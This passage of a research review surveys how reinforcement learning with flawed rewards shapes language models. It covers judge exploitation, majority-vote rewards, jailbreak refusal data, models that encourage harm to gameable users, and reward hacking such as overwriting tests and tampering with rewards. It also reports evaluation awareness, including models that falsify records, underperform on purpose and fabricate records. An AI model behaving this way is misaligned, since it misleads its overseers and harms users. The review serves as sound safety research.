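The scorer's overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. One scorer accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided scorer made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it kept pushing the model to overestimate or underestimate. Using an accurate scorer every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing runs needed it every other step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

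These experiments only concern arithmetic, but the same reasoning suggests how a flawed judge could change a model's behaviour. A judge that slightly favours warm answers would harm honesty more in a model whose warm answers are usually flattering than in one whose warm answers are usually frank. To predict the effect, a developer would need to know both what the judge gets wrong and which traits go together in the model.

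Models also learn to exploit faults that no one planted. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge was a language model that could be fooled by phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But when researchers planted eight biases in judges, models exploited only six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

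### Rewarding the majority answer

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on questions that have no answer key. It answers each question many times, and every response that matches the most common answer earns a reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be incorrect, or the most common answer in a finite sample may differ from the most probable one.

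The reward can be accurate at first, even when the majority answer is usually wrong. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong responses did not match the wrong majority and so correctly received no reward. This accuracy can fall as the model converges on its most common answers. In another run, it dropped from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the model's reward kept rising. Average scores can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi report from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, although their average accuracy held steady or rose.

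GRPO can make the problem worse when it rewards responses for matching the most common answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem and found that common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unpredictable. The most common answer is therefore less reliable when few responses agree on it, yet GRPO then gives each of those responses a larger advantage. If two responses out of eight agree, each gets +1.73, and if six do, each gets +0.58. The total is about 3.46 in both cases, so training favours the doubtful answer as strongly as the well-supported one.

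When Yu and colleagues replaced these advantages with fixed values, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024. Fixing the advantages and also removing answers of medium frequency raised the model's average over three benchmarks by only 1.1 points. A final round of training the model to imitate its own majority answers added another 5.9 points. Most of this model's improvement therefore came from imitation rather than from repairing the faulty signal.

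When two answers start out nearly equally common, chance can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the second most common answer ends up winning. In the simplest case, where training on one answer does not affect the others except through their competition, it is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

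where *g* is the starting gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, *η* is the size of the training steps, *σ* measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is half as large as the noise term *σ*√*η*, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. With steps a quarter of the size, the noise term halves and the chance drops to 16%. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of a third answer can drag down one leader more than the other. Hwang and colleagues found that the outcome was nearly permanent. None of the 1,792 questions that had settled on an answer, in the sets they kept training, later switched to another.

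The theory covers only one-token multiple-choice answers, so applying it to how a model behaves is speculative. But if a model is about equally likely to flatter a user and to be frank, majority rewards might make it settle on either one, and two runs with the same data could produce assistants with different habits.

### What majority rewards did to refusals

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested majority rewards on five small assistants that already had some safety training. When training used only mathematics problems, 14 of the 15 harmfulness measurements changed by six points or less. In the other, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of harmful responses on one test fell from 35% to 5%.

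The team then mixed in jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to similar prompts before and after training, with a column for each set of jailbreaks.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
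| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour is dominant, making safe models safer and unsafe ones more harmful. Most results in the table fit this conclusion, but the smallest Qwen model gave harmful responses to 74% of the Llama artifacts prompts before training and to none afterwards.

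Their explanation for why refusals gained more than harmful answers may account for this too. The scoring program took the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end the same way, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Out of 64 votes, 17 refusals with the same last token would beat 47 harmful answers, as long as no more than 16 of the harmful ones shared a last token. The majority depends on which responses the program treats as the same, and a developer could easily get this wrong without noticing.

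When the team replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts, the effect reversed, and three models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B) became more likely to comply with JailbreakV-28k requests. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward strengthened compliance in general. This is close to the accidental value shifts people fear, since the experiment never rewarded harm.

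### Users who reward harmful advice

A faulty reward can also come from people who like bad advice. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings where a language model played the user and rated each response.

In the therapy setting, users tell a therapy chatbot about continuing problems such as heavy drinking. In the advice setting, a general assistant answers people who are thinking about something harmful they have not tried, such as smoking to stay thin. In the politics setting, users ask the assistant for its opinions. Half the users in each setting are "gameable", meaning they reward encouragement or agreement even when it is bad for them. The rest reward cautious or balanced answers. The prompt contains clues about which kind each user is.

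Eshuijs and colleagues trained each model with GRPO on 600 prompts, with five responses to each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. A separate judge rated how strongly each response encouraged the harmful behaviour or took the user's political side. They measured exploitation as the largest gap during training between the ratings for gameable users and those for other users. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' exploitation and three of their other properties, where +1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

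| Setting | Model size | General capability | Score on a sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
| Politics | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Higher scores on the sycophancy benchmark mean less flattery. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as therapists but more when acting as general advisers, although both settings involve someone considering something harmful.

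To find out why, the team gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy setting. Describing the assistant as a therapist was enough to stop larger models from exploiting users more than smaller ones did. Explicitly describing the user as vulnerable had a small and unreliable effect. The relationship between model size and exploitation came close to the one in the therapy setting only when the team also removed the difference in writing style between gameable users, who sounded eager for approval, and the others. Larger models seem better both at following an explicit cue for caution and at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants encouragement.

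The three rewards also differed in how much they favoured harm. Among the models' responses to gameable users, harmfulness alone explained 65% of the variation in reward in the politics setting, 29% in the advice setting and 5% in the therapy setting. A model acting as a therapist could, for example, get a good rating by asking the user questions. The results show that capable models had a safe way to score well as therapists, although they don't measure what the reward would have favoured among all possible responses.

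### How much protection earlier safety training gave

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that safety training protects a model during on-policy training because the model then produces few harmful responses for the reward to reinforce. To test whether size alone explained the protection, they ran the therapy experiment on two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest assistants did, while assistants of the same size hardly exploited them. This is good evidence that post-training provided the protection, although it comes from only two base models and one setting.

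They also suggest that off-policy training would bypass this protection. This is consistent with Cho and colleagues' finding that imitation damaged safety more, but all the new runs used GRPO, so the comparison relies on earlier studies.

The protection was also hard to predict. Qwen1.5 assistants with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began the therapy setting with no measurable gap. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed there for the first half of training, then rose sharply and passed the two smaller models. Comparing the probabilities each starting model assigned to harmful and safe responses did not predict the pattern either.

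Most of the seven safety benchmarks were no more useful. Jailbreak resistance, for example, had correlations with exploitation between −0.09 and +0.21. The sycophancy benchmark predicted exploitation well in the advice setting, where the models learned to respond to a wish for approval. But capability predicted it even better, and with only 11 models it is hard to separate the two effects. In the politics setting, removing a single model could eliminate the relationship with sycophancy. A discrimination benchmark correlated significantly with exploitation in two settings, but in opposite directions, so a developer could not have used it as a general warning.

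### Reward hacking that spreads

These experiments measured bad conduct in the setting that rewarded it. A more worrying possibility is that a model that learns to cheat on one task will become untrustworthy elsewhere. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found this in a 2025 study of reward hacking in production training environments. The misalignment appeared in safety evaluations and in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent. Denison and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on easy forms of cheating went on to more serious ones, including tampering with their own reward, and that standard safety training did not prevent this.

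MacDiarmid and colleagues also found remedies that worked, including inoculation prompting and more varied safety training. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that, as with insecure code, the misalignment spread because of what the cheating implied about the model's character. If the model had learned only a trick for one kind of task, permission to use the trick should make little difference to its behavior on other tasks.

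Both studies are hard to generalise from. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that both used closed models and gave few details about the models or their training, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiments or tell which features of the models mattered.

Results from open models suggest that what a model imitated earlier can affect whether it learns to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could earn rewards by overwriting the tests meant to check their work. Six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models, both Qwen, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving. The numbers are too small to show that the examples made cheating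 more common, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning can amplify habits a model picked up after pretraining, not just those of the base model.

### A trained habit that overrides a request

A reward can also teach a habit that its designers consider harmless but that later conflicts with what a user wants. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied where models put their final answers. Before training, when asked to put its answer after four hash signs, Qwen2.5-7B did so 95% of the time. The team then trained it on school-level mathematics problems with a reward that required the answer in a box, and asked for the hash signs again.

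Compliance fell sharply in four of five training runs, to 60%, 26%, 60% and 21%, and rose to 98% in the fifth. When the model didn't comply in the four worse runs, it almost always used the box instead. The same four runs did worse and the fifth did better when the team worded the request in two other ways, so the variation came mostly from the training runs rather than the wording.

A second experiment shows that a small difference in training data can produce such a preference. Chang and colleagues trained a model to imitate 7,377 solutions in two versions that differed only in whether hash signs or a box marked the final answer. The model originally scored 56 points lower with hash signs than with the box. After training on the hash version, it scored 54 points higher with hash signs, while training on the boxed version left its original preference almost unchanged.

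The effect was not universal. When the team trained OLMo-2 to answer in either JSON or XML, the choice of format changed its compliance with later requests by less than one point. Before training, OLMo-2 had already followed both kinds of request more than 97% of the time. But Qwen had also been good at following the request for hash signs before training, so good initial compliance does not guarantee that a model will keep complying.

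The preference for boxed answers matters here, though it is not a value in the moral sense, because developers want an assistant to follow the user's request. A reward for correct mathematics unintentionally weakened that behavior. An evaluation that asked only for boxed answers would not have revealed the problem.

### Selecting a persona or learning a strategy

Some of these changes seem to select an existing habit. Rewarding the word "python" brought out a whole way of answering that the models already used some of the time. Others look more like new strategies. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues rewarded correct answers only when an automatic detector classified the response as something other than English. Qwen began answering in Chinese, which it could already do. OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the detector misclassify the response. Pretraining probably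 didn't make this a habit, although the model could have found it gradually by chance.

Exploiting gameable users is harder to classify. A model that encourages only the users who want encouragement might have learned a strategy for this particular reward, but a people-pleasing character would do the same, since it would match each user's recklessness or caution. Even a sudden change during training doesn't show which explanation is right. In the simple two-option case, where the log-odds rise in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), a behaviour that grows from 0.1% to 50% of responses spends 89% of that time below 1%. Steady selection of a rare behaviour can therefore look like the sudden discovery of a new one, as in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

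To rule out selection, researchers would need to sample at least as many responses from the starting model as it produces during training, and check whether the behaviour was already there. Eshuijs and colleagues drew 100 responses from each model in each setting. If a model gave harmful encouragement in one response out of 1,000, a sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time. But training drew about 1,500 responses to gameable users, which would have a 78% chance of including at least one case of it.

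Researchers could then test the trained model on unrelated subjects. If training on advice had made the model a people-pleaser in general, it should also praise bad code and agree with false claims about history, whereas if it had learned only a strategy for giving advice, its behavior on other subjects should change little. As a further check, researchers could repeat the training with a prompt that openly asks for encouragement, which should do more to prevent a general change in character than to prevent a strategy limited to advice.

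Both explanations can be true of one model. Training might first make it try to please users more often, which it could already do, and then teach it new ways to recognise what each user wants to hear. Samples from the starting model would then show the harmful behaviour, but not the ability to choose the right targets. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models were better at picking up on a user's tone, which fits this possibility, but they measured exploitation only in the setting where each model trained.

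## What alignment evaluations can show before and after fine-tuning

Suppose a developer tests an assistant for honesty, trains it with a reward for honest answers and tests it again, and the score rises from 70% to 82%. The developer needs separate evidence to conclude that the model now answers honestly 82% of the time in real use, that the reward made it more honest, and that it will stay about as honest if someone trains it a little further. The first conclusion depends on how closely the test resembles real use and whether the scorer reads the answers correctly. To check the second, the developer has to train and test other copies of the model without that reward. To check the third, someone has to train the model further and test it again.

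### How much of a change the reward explains

Shao and colleagues might have credited the correct rewards with all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain if they had not also trained the model with random rewards.

The same comparison would work for an alignment reward. If a model's honesty score rose by 12 points with the intended reward and by 9 points in copies trained on the same prompts with random rewards, the developer could credit only 3 points to the reward's preference for honest answers. The other 9 would come from something both kinds of training share, such as the prompts, the algorithm, or a fault in the starting model that almost any training repairs.

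The subtraction measures what the reward's content added to an otherwise identical run. An honesty reward might still be able to produce more than three points by itself, because it might have repaired the same fault even if random rewards could not. The test can also understate the difference if the model reaches the maximum score. If the model had started at 88%, a 12-point gain would have taken it to that maximum, and a harder test might have shown a larger difference.

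Three points may also be noise. Suppose the developer trains eight copies with each kind of reward, and the gains within each group have a standard deviation of four points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{8} + \frac{4^2}{8}} = 2$$

points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, the developer would need about 28 runs of each kind.

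Random rewards are only one of the controls that the mathematics experiments suggest.

| Control | What the developer would do | What it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Train copies on the same prompts with rewards that ignore honesty | Gains that do not need the reward's content |
| Prompt only | Ask the untrained model to be honest, or show it examples | Conduct the model already shows on request |
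| Format only | Reward any answer that states a confidence level, accurate or not | Gains from presentation |
| Other model families | Repeat the training on models with different pretraining | Effects peculiar to one family |
| New test questions | Write questions after the model's training data end | Answers the model remembers |
| Many training runs | Report the average and the spread | Lucky runs |

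Each of these would have changed how people read at least one result in mathematics. For example, in Mao and colleagues' experiment with gibberish problems, the best run looked impressive, but the runs lowered the score on average.

If a fair coin assigns the random rewards, updates could be larger or smaller than with the real judge, because the size of an update in GRPO depends on how many responses in a group earn a reward. Shuffling the judge's scores among the responses in each group would give a closer match. Each group would keep its mix of high and low rewards, but honest responses would gain no advantage on average.

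### When only the place of the answer changes

Training can also raise a score by changing where the model writes its answers, even if the answers stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that correcting format accounted for much of the gain from training on one problem. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured a similar effect in published models that other teams had trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects.

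One test question asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the right option in an ordinary sentence. The trained model put the same option in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second one right. Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, it reported that training had raised accuracy by 30.6 points. Lyu's own program, which accepts a clearly stated answer in either place, found a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs. Lyu calls the missing fraction the format share:

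$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{reported}}} = \frac{30.6 - 9.8}{30.6} \approx 68\%$$

Here *g* is the gain according to the original program or to Lyu's fixed one.

The headline figure of 82% pools 46 such comparisons. Each uses a base model and its trained successor, one of three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro or ARC-Challenge), one of two prompts, and one scoring program from a public repository. The four model pairs all come from the SimpleRL project, and each model has about 7 billion parameters. Lyu kept only comparisons in which the gain was clearly positive under the public program and the fixed program could parse both models' answers about equally well. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the fixed program.

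The 82% is a share of the gains that certain programs measure on outputs Lyu generated. It is not an estimate for the gains that the models' developers published, and it does not cover improvement in mathematics itself, where both models in a pair already boxed nearly all their answers. Within those limits, it is fairly robust. The share is 75% when every comparison with a non-zero gain is included, and 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead of the fixed program.

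The format share depends heavily on the scoring program and the model. On the same ARC-Challenge outputs, a program that also looks for option letters in the text measured a gain of only 1.0 point, and Lyu thinks the fixed program's 9.8 points is too high. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval that includes zero. The base version of that model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to.

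Safety tests are open to the same error, since a program or another model has to classify each response as a refusal or not. Suppose a model declines 60% of harmful requests before training, half the time by saying "I cannot" and half the time by changing the subject. A program that searches for "I cannot" reports a refusal rate of 30%. After training, the model declines 65% of requests and uses the phrase every time it declines, so the program reports a gain of 35 points when the real gain is five. Rescoring the stored responses with a second scorer would reveal this error without any new training.

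### Refusals that vary from one sample to the next

A scorer can judge only the responses a model gave, and these can vary because language models choose tokens partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choices are, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using four temperatures and five seeds for each request. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

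Depending on the assistant, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of this variation was between refusing and giving hedged, partial help. Counting partial help as refusal lowered the average share of requests with more than one label from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowered it to 17.8%. Labels varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly varied for requests about self-harm. They seem to vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful.

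Some of the apparent changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical responses under all five seeds for 154 requests, but the judge assigned different labels to those responses for 9 of them. For Llama, this happened with only 1 of the 643 requests that had identical responses.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. Larsen argues that evaluators who use different seeds could therefore reach contradictory conclusions about a model. This is a danger for claims about a single request, but much less of one for an overall score. Even if a quarter of the 876 requests each had a 50% chance of refusal, the refusal rate from a single pass would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Differences between training runs can be far larger. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, compliance with a user's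 request ranged from 21% to 98% across five runs of the same training.

The variation also matters for misuse, because a user can ask again. Among the 454 combinations of model and request that ever led to full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to get it was two. All four assistants have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave more consistently.

### Models that recognise a test

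A model that recognises when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can give consistent and correctly scored answers in the test and still behave differently elsewhere. This matters for the selection view because training may favour behaving well when tested over behaving well in general, and evaluators cannot easily distinguish the two from a test alone.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to consider written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Both organisations warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected these results.

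In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) looked for the origin of this awareness in o3 by examining part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

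They also tracked a broader behavior they call metagaming, reasoning about rewards, graders or monitoring that are not part of the scenario. Metagaming became more common too, even in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

The starting rate of 2% suggests that reinforcement learning amplified something the model already did. But the model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for its overseers, and the meaning of these words changed during training, which looks less like selecting a habit from pretraining. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not find the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment, so a check for such a persona could miss a change in how a model reasons about tests.

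At this stage, o3's rate of misaligned actions went up and down with no clear overall change, even as its awareness increased. The effects of later training, including alignment training, varied widely from one test to another.

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

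The apparent success in the first row may have come from a real change in the model's reasons, or the model may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders while still acting on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which happened.

Experiments disagree on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that awareness expressed in a model's written output had little causal effect on open models' benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that it increased refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, and the joint study by Apollo and OpenAI found that it reduced covert actions. Written awareness may also be too narrow a measure. In another experiment the paper describes, fine-tuning on invented documents about how evaluations work made models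 score as safer, even though they never mentioned a test.

Later models show more signs of evaluation awareness. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

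A small experiment suggests that the effect of evaluation awareness on models' behaviour may also be changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted Anthropic's models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2 but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

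### Conduct in tests and in real use

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model carrying out a long task respected warnings it came across. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

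The models often seem to have misidentified the test's purpose. When a model's written reasoning identified the purpose correctly, the model respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When the reasoning described the test as measuring resistance to malicious instructions planted in the task, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because the model treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

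This may explain part of the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark. The OpenAI study matched test and real situations only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers used simulated deployment to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. Deliberately challenging prompts did so for seven, about as many as guessing would. A model can still recognise a simulation, for instance when a simulated tool returns inconsistent results.

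Most people who use an assistant never change its parameters, so its present behaviour matters to them, whether a specific reward made it honest or almost any training would have. If it behaves well in real conversations, a developer can reasonably count that as success. OpenAI makes a related argument for letting outside researchers judge models on real conversations, which are less likely to look like tests.

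This is a good reply to people who dismiss safety scores because training "only selected" the safe behaviour. But it has limits even for a model that never changes, because ordinary conversations rarely contain the situations where a failure would do the most harm. So OpenAI also uses automated auditors to search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. The reply is weakest for a model that someone intends to train again.

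### After a little more training

Two models with the same safety score can respond differently to the same further training. Mao and colleagues showed the same for arithmetic, using two OLMo-2 checkpoints that began with equal scores. Qi and colleagues found a similar difference in safety between Llama 2 and Gemma. Both models rarely gave harmful answers at first, but fine-tuning them to summarise conversations made Llama 2 far less safe and hardly affected Gemma. The original scores did not indicate that Llama 2 was more fragile, and the two models differ in too many ways for the result to show why it was.

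The idea of reachability, from Mao and colleagues, suggests how to measure this fragility. It concerns how far a score could rise, but for safety the more useful quantity is how far the score could *fall* under training that no one intends to be harmful:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_B(\theta_0) = S(\theta_0) - \inf_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[S(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here *S* is the safety score, *θ₀* is the model under test, *B* is the training budget, and 𝒜 ranges over a stated set of harmless training procedures. Evaluators can't try every procedure, and testing only a few would tend to underestimate the loss.

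An evaluator could make copies of the finished assistant and train each one briefly on a harmless task, such as summarising, writing database queries or solving mathematics problems. With three tasks and five seeds for each, this takes 15 short runs. The evaluator would then repeat the original safety tests and compare the results with the untouched model's. The tests should also include ordinary questions, because a model that has started giving nonsensical answers may score as harmless.

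The evaluator should report the average, the spread across runs, and the worst run. An average of 5% harmful answers could come from five runs at 5%, or from four at 1% and one at 21%. A developer planning to train the model only once would want to know which of these happened.

The closest published experiment is probably the one by Eshuijs and colleagues, who measured behaviour during 300 steps of further training and found that most safety benchmarks had not predicted it. They cite Ren and colleagues' finding that most such benchmarks mainly reflect general capability, which may partly explain the result. Their main comparison took 99 runs, so tests of this kind are feasible at least for small open models. But the experiment measured resistance to a bad reward, and a model that resists one could still stop refusing harmful requests after learning to summarise.

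The choice of training method would also affect the result. An earlier study of the same kind of users sampled 160 responses at a time, each to a different prompt, and trained only on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that this can give a large influence to a rare harmful response that pleases its user. GRPO, which they used instead, makes this less likely. An assistant could seem durable under one method and fragile under the other, so an evaluator would have to test with the kind of training that the model is likely to undergo.
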